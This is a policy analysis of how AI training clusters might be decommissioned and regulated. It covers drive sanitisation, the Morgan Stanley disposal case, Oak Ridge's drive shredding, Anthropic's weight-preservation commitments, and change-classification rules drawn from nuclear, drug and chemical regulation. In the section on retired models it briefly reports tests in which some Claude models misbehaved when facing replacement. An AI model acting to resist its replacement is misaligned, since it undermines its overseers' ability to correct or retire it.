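Sanitisation means making data on a storage device unrecoverable by a stated level of effort. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) describes three methods: clear, purge and destroy. The IEEE's 2022 standard, IEEE 2883, uses the same three but calls the last "destruct". SP 800-88 covers how to choose a method and run a sanitisation programme. For techniques other than cryptographic erasure, its current revision refers readers to IEEE 2883 or another approved standard. A permit that cited only SP 800-88 would therefore not specify which command a technician should run on which drive.

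Clearing a drive means using its normal write commands to overwrite every location a user can reach. This stops a buyer from reading the old data just by plugging in the drive, but it works poorly on the solid-state drives common in AI servers, which have spare capacity and move data around internally to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900. The other 124 gigabytes can still contain old data after the overwrite. If that data were a bank's customer records, this would be a serious breach. An eighth of a model's weights would probably not run by itself, but the owner cannot choose which parts remain, and similar remnants on other drives could supply the missing parts.

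Purging must prevent data recovery by the best laboratory methods while leaving the drive potentially reusable. Those methods include electron microscopy and reading the raw signal from a disk on a test stand (Hibbard, 2022, *Storage Sanitization*). Suhler (2023), in *Storage Sanitization*, describes three ways to purge a drive with its built-in sanitise command: overwriting everything, which is slow on large drives; erasing a solid-state drive's memory block by block, which is faster; and replacing the key on a drive that encrypts all its data. A purge must also reach the drive's caches and buffers (Suhler, 2024, *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution*).

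Destruction makes the data unrecoverable and the device useless for storage. It may be the only option for a drive too broken to run a sanitise command. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave portions readable. Degaussing, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, does not work on solid-state drives and can disable a device without removing its data.

Hibbard recommends against destroying drives if another method is adequate, which suits an AI cluster because working drives have resale value. But the owner then has to trust the manufacturer, because users may be unable to find out how a drive carries out a sanitise command. Clearing is too weak for the unpublished weights of a frontier model, which a foreign intelligence service might want. A reasonable minimum would be to purge working drives and destroy failed ones.

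### How cryptographic erasure works and fails

A self-encrypting drive generates a random key and uses it to encrypt everything it writes. The drive often stores this key encrypted with a second key. To erase the data, the drive destroys either key. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but reading it would require breaking the cipher or guessing the key. Destroying a key typically takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 10-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes a second would take about 11 hours.

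Cryptographic erasure is also convenient when several companies share a storage system. Cloud tenants usually have no physical access to the drives, so destroying a key may be their only way to purge them. If each tenant has its own key, a departing tenant's data can be erased without affecting the others'. Chandramouli and Hibbard still prefer to sanitise the whole device where possible, because data can end up outside the area meant for it.

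Destroying the encryption key protects only data that the drive encrypted before storing it. If a developer saved checkpoints unencrypted for a month and then turned encryption on, destroying the key may leave those checkpoints readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard say not to purge a drive this way if that happened, or if nobody knows whether it did.

Surviving copies of the key are a second danger. Companies back up keys so that they don't lose their data if a fault occurs, and anyone who later finds a backup can decrypt the drive. Encryption software is riskier than a self-encrypting drive in this respect, because it often stores keys where other software can read them.

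Erasure can also fail without any sign. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement from an imaginary drive maker, describing a drive that tries to rewrite any defective spot where the key is stored and can still report success. Inspecting the drive afterwards would not show whether a key survives, since encrypted data looks random either way. Confidence in the erasure has to come from the drive's design and from records of every key.

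### Morgan Stanley: what happens without oversight

*In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how the investment firm did not activate encryption on its branch-office devices until 2018, although the devices already supported it. Because of a software flaw, the devices then encrypted only new data. When the firm later checked its records, it could not find 42 of the devices. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the findings.

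The larger failure involved two data centres that Morgan Stanley closed in 2016, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The bank hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe the devices and resell them, and Morgan Stanley would get 60% to 70% of the proceeds. The moving company soon stopped using the specialist and sold devices to a different firm, which understood that they had already been wiped. The moving company continued to bill Morgan Stanley for wiping.

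The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many stored no data, but 53 were disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives. Morgan Stanley's rules prohibited moving several drives from one array together without secure transport, because striping spreads data across the drives and makes one hard to read without most of the others. The movers took the arrays away with the drives still installed, and the firm that bought the arrays resold them that way.

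The moving company forwarded documents that it called certificates of destruction. They showed only that the buyer had taken possession of the drives, but the problem went unnoticed because nobody read them. Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the drives in an online auction and could see the firm's data. In 2021 the firm recovered 14 more drives, 13 of which contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. The only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes were destroyed is an email that Morgan Stanley received about 18 months later.

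The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), which supervises national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million over the closures. The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty in 2022. Morgan Stanley later paid a further $6.5 million, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Recovers $6.5 Million from Morgan Stanley*.

An AI developer could make all of these mistakes with checkpoints. It might be less likely to hear about them, because a fragment of a weights file is a long run of numbers that doesn't identify its owner, whereas the consultant could see whose data he had. The penalties also rested largely on duties to protect customers' information, which rarely cover weights.

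Inventory records can conflict even when they are honest. In 2017 the moving company certified that 61 of Morgan Stanley's servers, with 244 hard drives, had been destroyed, but the serial numbers did not match the firm's records because each drive had more than one and the two companies had recorded different ones. Since the drives no longer existed, Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the listed drives were its own. An approval rule should specify which serial number to record and when.

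### Oak Ridge: what destruction takes

Oak Ridge's destruction of the Alpine drives was much better organised and took nearly two months. Shredding the roughly 42,500 drives at ten seconds each accounted for only 118 hours, or about three working weeks. Much of the remaining time presumably went on removing and moving drives by hand. A regulator that required destruction on site should expect similar timescales for large storage systems.

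Shredding a drive may not make its data unrecoverable. Paul Abston, who leads a computing infrastructure group at Oak Ridge, said nobody could rebuild a working drive from the pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *ORNL shreds 250 petabytes of disk drives from the Summit supercomputer*. But a laboratory that could read the fragments would not need a working drive. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that shredding becomes less effective as drives store data more densely, and advise against it for all but the least sensitive data.

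A shredded piece of a hard drive can still hold a lot of data. If a 10-terabyte drive uses 14 disk surfaces of about 5,000 square millimetres each, every square millimetre stores about 140 megabytes. A one-centimetre square would then hold about 14 gigabytes on each side, or 1.4% of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. Reading it would take an expensive laboratory, if it is possible at all, and an attacker would need matching fragments from many drives to assemble a usable model. Shredding is therefore probably safer for weights than for personal records, where one fragment can do harm. An owner can reduce the risk further by purging each working drive before shredding it. Solid-state drives need a finer shredder, because a whole memory chip can pass between coarse blades.

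### Keeping the weights of retired models

A decommissioning rule might require developers to delete weights that some of them want to keep. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again and to let researchers study them. It also cites tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process under these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

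Anthropic can wipe a departing cluster and still keep its promise to preserve weights, because it did not promise to keep them on any particular machine and can preserve one copy elsewhere. The promise also does not cover the many intermediate checkpoints of a training run, or experimental models that the company never put to significant use. These probably make up most of the weights on a training cluster's storage. The archive can be small, since fifty models of two terabytes each would fit on ten drives like Alpine's.

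A rule that required operators to destroy every copy of a model would directly conflict with the promise. A regulator might want every copy destroyed if it considered the model too dangerous to exist, but retiring a cluster is not a good reason to require this. For ordinary retirements, a better rule would require the operator to purge the departing hardware and report where any preserved copy is. The regulator may want a copy to survive, for example as evidence about an accident.

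Preserving model weights makes cryptographic erasure harder to manage. A developer that keeps an encrypted archive for decades must back up its key, because losing the key would make the archived weights unreadable. Those backups would defeat cryptographic erasure on any drive that leaves the cluster and used the same key. The archive therefore needs keys that the developer has never used on the cluster's storage.

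Anthropic's promise also does not cover what happens if the company fails. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if it is not yet safe to release them. Without such a plan, an archive could pass to a liquidator with the company's other assets.

### Copies elsewhere

Even a perfect purge of one device leaves copies of the weights on other devices intact. A developer can send a terabyte to another site in under three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the original drive may show no sign of the transfer. A company that serves its model from several data centres already has copies in all of them. Purging a drive also removes any evidence on it of whether it ever held the weights.

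Records of sanitisation also cannot prove that no copy of the weights remains. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device, with its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name of the person who checked the result. But if the owner did not track its drives from the day they arrived, they note, the certificates show only that it sanitised those drives, not that it found all of them. A regulator could compare the certificates with a list of every drive that entered the building and find missing devices, like Morgan Stanley's 42. The comparison would still miss copies sent over the network, which only transfer logs and inspections at the developer's other sites might reveal.

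## How do other regulated industries tell a major change from a minor one?

About two of Alpine's drives failed each day at Oak Ridge, so a rule requiring official approval for every replacement would have overwhelmed both the laboratory and its regulator. An approval rule needs a test that exempts small changes. Nuclear, pharmaceutical and chemical plants have used such tests for decades, and the European Union now has two for AI.

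Lawmakers can separate major changes from minor ones by listing the changes that need approval, requiring each change to be judged by its effect on risk, requiring a comparison with what the regulator originally approved, or setting a numerical threshold. Most laws combine several of these methods, and nearly all leave it to the company that wants the change to decide whether it is major or minor.

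### Lists of changes

The US federal regulation *§ 95.19 Changes to security practices and procedures* requires sites that hold classified nuclear information to get approval before making any change to the facility's name, location, security procedures or floor plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, counts moving classified material from one room to another as a change of location. If a change to the security plan is minor and does not affect security, the operator can make it without prior approval and report it within 30 days.

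A list is easy to apply, because an operator and an inspector will usually agree on whether something has changed rooms. But it catches harmless moves to the room next door and misses any change that its drafters did not think of. Drafters often add a catch-all for this reason. The eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* defines a "major decommissioning activity" at a nuclear power plant as one that does any of the following:

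- permanently removes major radioactive components;
- permanently modifies the structure of the containment, the building around the reactor that holds in radioactive material;
- dismantles components for shipment that contain waste above a set level of radioactivity (greater than class C).

"Major radioactive components" include the reactor vessel, the steam generators and the large coolant pipes, plus "other large components that are radioactive to a comparable degree". The last phrase covers unusual designs but leaves room for argument over what is comparable.

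The US Food and Drug Administration lists changes to drugs under three tiers in section 314.70 of its regulations. A manufacturer needs the agency's approval before it sells a drug made with a major change, such as a new formulation. For a moderate change, it must notify the agency at least 30 days before distributing the drug, although a few moderate changes, such as extra quality checks, can take effect as soon as the agency receives the notice. Minor changes, such as a differently shaped bottle for the same number of tablets, go into an annual report.

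The lists are based on whether a change has a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these bear on safety or effectiveness. This general test also determines the tier of any change that isn't listed.

The agency's guidance sorts relocations by what moves and where it goes. Regardless of distance, moving production to a site that the agency has never inspected for that type of operation is a major change, while moving only the outer packaging work is a minor one.

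### Effect on risk

American nuclear plants make most of their technical changes under the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the possible accidents and the methods for calculating their effects. A "change" includes removing equipment, as well as adding or modifying it, if this affects a design function or how the plant performs it. The section still applies after a reactor has permanently shut down.

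The operator must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence, or if it would do any one of eight things:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
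4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from the report's method of analysis.

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the review of a repair or other change into an applicability check, a screening and a full evaluation. The operator first asks whether a more specific rule governs the change, then whether the change affects anything the safety report relies on. The operator applies the eight criteria only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes.

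Under the older wording, any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident could trigger a review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) adopted the present criteria in a rule that set out a "minimal increase principle". Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, takes a similar approach. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an operator may not, on its own authority, downgrade equipment from the safety-related class or make more than a minimal cut in defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.

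A proposed rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators satisfy the first two criteria with a probabilistic risk assessment. This model estimates how often damage to the reactor core, or a large early release of radioactive material, would occur. The NRC would have to have accepted the model for an earlier application, and the model would have to cover the whole proposed change. Operators could still use engineering judgement instead. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

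Nuclear security plans have a looser test. Under section 50.54(p), an operator needs approval for any change that would "decrease the effectiveness" of the plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in a 1995 notice that this meant the plan's overall effectiveness, so an operator could remove a camera and add a patrol without approval if the plan as a whole was no weaker. The Commission's *§ 72.186 Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* sets a similar test for spent-fuel stores.

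The security test is flexible, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a patrol makes up for the loss of a camera. Many of these rules may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would replace some detailed security requirements with performance goals and have spent-fuel stores submit plan updates less often.

All tests of this kind depend on someone having analysed the risk. The fifth and sixth nuclear criteria are meant to catch new dangers, but they work only if the operator's engineers think of those dangers during the evaluation. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can consult a safety report that runs to thousands of pages. An industry without such a document has no agreed baseline for judging "no more than a minimal increase".

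### Effect on the original approval

Chemical plants in the United States use a simpler comparison. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes. Section 1910.119(l) of its standards exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If a technician swaps a pump for another that meets the same specification, the procedure does not apply. For any other change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, the company must first consider:

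- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any new operating instructions;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The company authorises the change itself. OSHA does not approve the change or receive notice of it, and normally sees the paperwork only during an inspection or after an accident.

The exemption is safe only if the specification covers every property that affects safety. If a specification lists a valve's size and pressure rating but not its seal material, a new valve can match it exactly and still fail because the chemical in the pipe eats through the seal.

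The EU's AI Act uses a similar comparison for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Another company that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, so there is little evidence of how companies will interpret the definition.

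If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider can describe the expected changes in the original paperwork. Those changes then do not count as substantial and can go ahead without a new assessment. This avoids repeated reviews, but it also gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly, since a vague plan leaves more room for later changes. The assessor has to resist overly broad descriptions during the initial assessment, when the provider can still present the later changes as hypothetical.

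Change of purpose is the most useful part of the European definition for equipment that stays in place. A company that starts using a system for something new could need a fresh assessment even if it hasn't changed the software.

### Numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold avoids most of these disputes. The AI Act also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

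A modifier often cannot find out how much computing the original developer used. In that case, the guidelines substitute one third of a fixed legal threshold. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, this works out at:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A company can do this calculation before it starts work, without having to predict what the modified model will do. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of a modification's effect. A developer can remove a model's trained refusals with far less than 1% of the original computing. Two companies could also modify a model one after the other, each using 30% of the original amount. Neither would exceed the threshold, although the model would have had 60% more training. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

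Small steps can also add up under a threshold that limits each change separately. NRC staff have treated an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. Take a hypothetical accident with a calculated radiation dose of 5 units and a limit of 25. The gap is 20, so the operator can make a change that adds 2. Section 50.59 counts earlier changes as part of the safety report, so the next calculation starts from 7, and 10% of the remaining gap is 1.8. After *n* such changes the remaining gap is:

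20 × 0.9ⁿ

After seven changes, the remaining margin is 9.6 and the calculated dose has tripled to 15.4, though no single change counted as more than minimal. In a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the time, the agency's own advisory committee objected that the 10% figure had too little justification, even though the staff and the industry agreed on it, and said the management of incremental changes needed more explanation. The staff's reading did contain a partial remedy, because the dose could not exceed a fixed guideline for each type of accident, however many changes the operator made.

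### Notice and wait at retired reactors

Nuclear decommissioning is the best-developed example of notice and wait, in which the operator announces a step and may take it after a fixed period unless the regulator objects. The eCFR's *§ 50.82 Termination of license* sets out the sequence for power reactors.

An operator that decides to close a reactor must certify this to the NRC within 30 days, and must send a second certificate once the fuel is out of the reactor vessel. Once both are on file, the licence no longer allows the operator to run the reactor or put fuel back in. Within two years of shutdown, the operator submits a report on the planned work, schedule, expected cost and environmental effects. The NRC publishes the report for comment and holds a public meeting near the site. Major decommissioning activities can begin 90 days after the NRC receives the report, without any approval.

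The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1996) included the 90-day waiting period so that its staff could review the report and hold the meeting. Section 50.82 does not give the NRC a specific veto at the end of the period, but the agency keeps its general power to issue orders to a licensee. Even with notice, a licensee may not do certain work, including anything that would rule out unrestricted use of the site later, cause significant environmental effects that nobody has reviewed, or leave too little money to finish decommissioning. The licensee must tell the NRC in writing before departing from its report or significantly changing the schedule.

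The NRC gives its approval only towards the end of decommissioning. At least two years before the licence is due to end, the operator must submit a licence termination plan that covers the remaining dismantling, the clean-up and a final radiation survey. The NRC approves this plan by amending the licence. It ends the licence only after the operator has carried out the plan and the survey shows that the site meets the radiation criteria.

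Before 1996, an operator could not begin dismantling until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved a detailed plan and an environmental report, according to the Federal Register (1996). A later NRC rulemaking document says the Commission has since asked its staff to consider whether the decommissioning report should need approval. The regulations in force in July 2026 still did not require approval, and the new Part 53 has the same 90-day wait (eCFR).

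Smaller installations face a stricter rule than large power stations, whose owners only have to wait for a set period to pass. Research reactors, such as small ones at universities, and other non-power facilities need an approved decommissioning plan. The eCFR has a similar requirement for stores of spent fuel.

Notice and wait is easier to defend at a power reactor than in many other places. The most dangerous material has left the reactor before major work begins, the operator remains under licence throughout, and contamination stays on the site, where a surveyor can measure it. If the NRC misses a problem during the 90 days, it can usually still make the operator fix it. A regulator can't correct a missed problem this way once the owner has sold the equipment to an unknown buyer.

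The drug rules give the regulator more control during the wait. Within the 30 days, the Food and Drug Administration can tell the manufacturer that its "moderate" change is a major one, and the manufacturer must then wait for approval. The NRC's rules on quality-assurance programmes favour the operator more. Under the eCFR, a submitted change counts as accepted when the NRC confirms it in writing or after 60 days, whichever comes first, so a change can be accepted without a reply from the NRC.

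### When companies classify their own changes

The table below shows how much of the sorting falls to the company under each law.

| Rule | Who classifies the change | What triggers outside review | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plant changes (50.59) | Operator | A change to the technical specifications, or any of the eight criteria | Written evaluation; summary to the NRC at least every 24 months; records of plant changes until the licence ends |
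| Nuclear security plans (50.54(p)) | Operator | A decrease in the plan's effectiveness | Report within two months; records for three years |
| Reactor decommissioning (50.82) | Operator, using the NRC's definitions | Notice before major work; approval of the licence termination plan | Decommissioning report, written notice of departures, final survey |
| Drug manufacture (314.70) | Manufacturer, but the agency can move a change up a tier | Substantial potential for harm (approval) or moderate potential (notice) | Application supplement or annual report |
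| Chemical plants (1910.119(l)) | Employer | None | Written procedure and updated safety information, kept by the employer |
| High-risk AI systems (EU AI Act) | Provider, or the company making the change | Substantial modification, although many providers assess themselves | New assessment and technical documentation |
| General-purpose AI models (EU guidelines) | Company making the change | No prior review; new duties above one third of the original computing | Documentation of the modification |

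Self-classification spares the regulator much routine work, and the company usually knows its equipment best. But delays cost the company money, so it has a reason to call a change minor. Honest companies can also disagree with the regulator. The NRC acknowledged "confusion and inconsistencies" in how operators had applied the security test in the same 1995 notice that explained it. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that industry practice differed from the staff's expectations in some areas, although section 50.59 had been in use for decades.

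San Onofre, a nuclear power station in California, shows how expensive a doubtful classification can be. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators of both working reactors between 2009 and 2011. In these large vessels, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. The new ones fitted in the same place and did the same job, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy for them, and lacked the originals' central support. Edison itself had told the manufacturer in a 2004 letter that the new generators would not be like-for-like replacements.

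Edison obtained licence amendments for some related technical specifications. It then concluded, after an evaluation under section 50.59, that replacing the generators did not itself need an amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use. Inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes across the two reactors. The tubes had worn because the manufacturer's computer model underestimated how fast steam would flow past them. The leak was small and did not harm the public, but Edison never restarted either reactor and announced their permanent closure in June 2013.

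The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. Whether the replacement had legally required an amendment remained in dispute, and a full review might also have missed the modelling error. The case still shows the risk of letting operators classify their own changes, because Edison made the decisive judgement and the NRC checked it only through a sample inspection. It is also relevant to the NRC's July 2026 proposal to let operators change some methods of analysis without approval if the NRC has approved their programme for testing computer models. The safety of that arrangement would depend heavily on the quality of those programmes.

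One failure among the many changes that operators have made under section 50.59 does not show how often they misclassify a change. No regulator is known to publish an error rate, and one would be hard to calculate because most misclassified changes probably cause no accident and go unnoticed. Inspectors can check the written evaluations, provided that the agency has people who can follow the engineering. The NRC is losing more staff than normal and faces a proposed cut of nearly 200 full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people the agency had lost were its most experienced.

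## What should count as a major change to an AI training cluster?

AI training clusters have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's safety report against which to judge how much a change adds to risk. A regulator could instead define a major change by what it affects, because operators usually know in advance what a change will do to their chips, network, customers and drives. One possible wording, which is only an illustration, is:

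*A major change is one that raises a cluster's capacity past a set limit, sends chips or readable weights to a place or holder the regulator has not approved, joins the cluster to another, gives it a restricted user, returns it to training, or makes it harder to monitor.*

No known law or proposal contains this entire definition. The concept of a restricted user comes from American export law, and most of the material on capacity, location, custody and links comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The parts on weights and monitoring draw less on either source.

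### What a change can affect

Computing capacity is the easiest effect to measure. Export law and the draft treaty both calculate it by adding up the performance of individual chips, which an operator can do from its purchase records. Memory also matters. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so replacing each H100 in a cluster with an H200 would leave its capacity unchanged but allow it to run much larger models. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed, but they added a memory limit to stop people from secretly training a model across several small groups of chips. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes of memory in total, which would exceed that limit even though their computing capacity equals that of only ten H100s.

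A cluster's capacity also falls when its owner retires chips, and that is when a regulator most needs to be notified. An approval rule therefore has to count chips removed separately from chips added.

For location, the obvious measure is the number of H100-equivalents that leave a declared facility. Under the draft treaty, governments would give an international technical body at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within one country, and the move could not start until that body approved it. American export law once let companies in the data-centre validated end user programme move chips within a country only to another of their own authorised sites, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*. A location test has a weakness, because distance is a poor guide to danger. Carrying 20 chips across the street to an unlisted office may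 be more dangerous than trucking 1,000 chips to a guarded hall 500 miles away.

Custody means physical possession of the chips, regardless of who owns them. The draft treaty would let its technical body demand chain-of-custody records for transfers, and a regulator could count the chips that pass to unregistered holders. But registering a holder does not ensure that it handles the chips properly. Morgan Stanley, for example, did not notice when its moving company replaced the approved disposal firm with another buyer. A sale of shares can change who controls a cluster while the same technicians continue to look after it.

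Links to other clusters are harder to measure. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 gigabits a second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. That threshold helps identify a cluster spread across homes or offices, but routine traffic between two large data centres could exceed it. Suppose two sites train a trillion-weight model together and exchange two terabytes of updates, or 16,000 gigabits, after every step. At 25 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 640 seconds, leaving the chips idle most of the time. At 10 terabits a second, it would take 1.6 seconds. A limit of one terabit a second (16 seconds per exchange) would be a more useful warning sign for large sites, although developers can use slower links if they exchange updates less often.

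BIS asks whether linked data centres operate "as a unified whole", as quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The test does not specify a speed. Operators are already working out where this definition stops applying. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. A regulator should therefore record the links that operators remove as well as those they add.

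Such links are becoming more common because single sites are running out of power, cooling and space. Google's Virgo network, introduced in 2026, is meant to make a whole campus work as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect distant clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). Signals still take time to travel between regions, so two joined sites will usually achieve less than one site with the same number of chips.

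A cluster's use or users may change without any new equipment. For changes of user, one existing measure is BIS's 12-million-TPP limit for restricted companies. This limit can be hard to apply because tenants share machines, work moves between sites, and intermediaries can hide who ultimately receives the computing power, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out.

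The draft treaty controls use instead, by requiring approval for individual training runs. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. At the speed the drafters assume, 100,000 H100s would perform that many operations in under two minutes, so almost any training on a large cluster would need the inspectors' approval. A simpler national rule could require approval when a cluster returns from inference to training. But the boundary between the two is blurred, because much of the work in reinforcement learning looks like inference. The developer has the model generate large numbers of answers, then adjusts its weights according to how good they were.

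Current law gives little basis for treating the exposure of model weights as a major change, since BIS has withdrawn its export control on them. A regulator could count the devices that leave a site with unpublished weights still on them. This would miss copies sent over the network, and it would be a crude measure of harm, because one drive may hold the finished model while fifty others hold only fragments of abandoned experiments.

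The last effect is on the regulator's ability to monitor the cluster. American nuclear security rules require approval for changes that make a security plan less effective, and a similar test could apply to the meters, seals and cameras at a declared facility. One measure would be the number of hours without monitoring, though an hour's gap during a chip delivery matters more than a day's gap in an empty hall. Under the draft treaty, states would have to gather their chips into fewer places if the technical body asked. They would also aim to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, because mixing them could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues are unsure about the separation rule, because data centres often mix the two kinds of machine and rearranging them might be more trouble than monitoring them together.

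### Three tiers

The table below turns these effects into an illustrative rule. "Registered" holders are repairers, buyers and carriers that the regulator has accepted in advance.

| What the change affects | Prior approval | Notice and wait | Record only | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity | Rise of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more since the last approval | Rise of 1,000 or more, but under 10,000 | Smaller rise, or none | Units from export law and the draft treaty; limits illustrative |
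| Location of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents in 12 months to undeclared sites | More than 16 in 12 months to declared facilities or registered holders | 16 or fewer in 12 months | Draft treaty; tiers illustrative |
| Custody of chips | More than 16 in 12 months to unregistered holders | More than 16 in 12 months to registered holders | 16 or fewer in 12 months | Draft treaty; tiers illustrative |
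| Network links | New link to another cluster of 1 terabit a second or more | New link above 25 gigabits a second but below 1 terabit | Slower links; removal of a link | Draft treaty and export law; upper limit illustrative |
| Use or user | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies; return from inference to training | Any other new tenant with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Smaller tenants; move from training to inference | Export law for restricted users abroad; the rest illustrative |
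| Exposure of weights | Device with unencrypted weights leaves the site, or one with encrypted weights goes anywhere but a declared facility | Device with encrypted weights goes to a declared facility | Device leaves after purging or destruction | Illustrative |
| Monitoring | Gap of more than 24 hours, or lasting loss of access | Planned gap of up to 24 hours | Repairs that leave no gap | Adapted from nuclear security rules; limits illustrative |

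If a change has several effects, the strictest tier applies. An operator that swaps chips must classify the installation and the removal separately.

The capacity limits of 10,000 and 1,000 chips follow a rough estimate by Scher and colleagues of what governments could detect. They estimate that detection becomes doubtful at around 1,000 chips. An approval rule is easier to enforce if an operator who ignores it is likely to get caught. But the estimate is for whole data centres, and 10,000 extra chips in a hall that already has 100,000 would be harder to notice from outside.

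### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

Suppose the regulator has approved a training cluster of 100,000 H100s, with some chips leased to outside customers. The operator then proposes six changes, each to the cluster as originally approved.

| Proposed change | Capacity at the site afterwards (H100-equivalents) | Tier | Deciding effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace 500 failed chips like for like | 100,000 | Record only | None |
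| Replace 20,000 chips with ones 2.5 times as fast | 130,000 | Prior approval | Computing capacity |
| Move 512 chips to its other declared facility | 99,488 | Notice and wait | Location |
| Add a 10-terabit link to a second site with 50,000 H100s | 100,000 | Prior approval | Network links |
| Lease 800 chips to a restricted company | 100,000 | Prior approval | User |
| Send one unencrypted checkpoint drive out for repair | 100,000 | Prior approval | Exposure of weights |

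The 500 replacements leave the cluster as it was, so a list of serial numbers is enough. The failed chips need more attention, because 500 H100s are more than 31 times the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold and a repairer may be able to fix many of them. They can stay in a locked room on site without further paperwork, but sending them to a registered repairer would require notice.

The upgrade raises capacity by 30%:

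80,000 + (20,000 × 2.5) = 130,000

This would speed up training modestly. At half the chips' peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23 days on the original cluster and 18 on the upgraded one. The 20,000 chips that are removed could matter more, because a new owner that previously had no AI chips could use them to finish the same run in 117 days. A regulator that examined only the new chips would miss what may be the more important effect of the upgrade.

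The 512 chips fill 64 servers and make up about half a per cent of the cluster. Their combined TPP is 8.1 million, so they would not exceed the BIS limit even if a restricted company used all of them. But at the speed the drafters assume, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. Notice and a waiting period seem sufficient if the chips are moving to a declared facility, because they can still be monitored there. If they were going to an ordinary warehouse, the operator would need approval.

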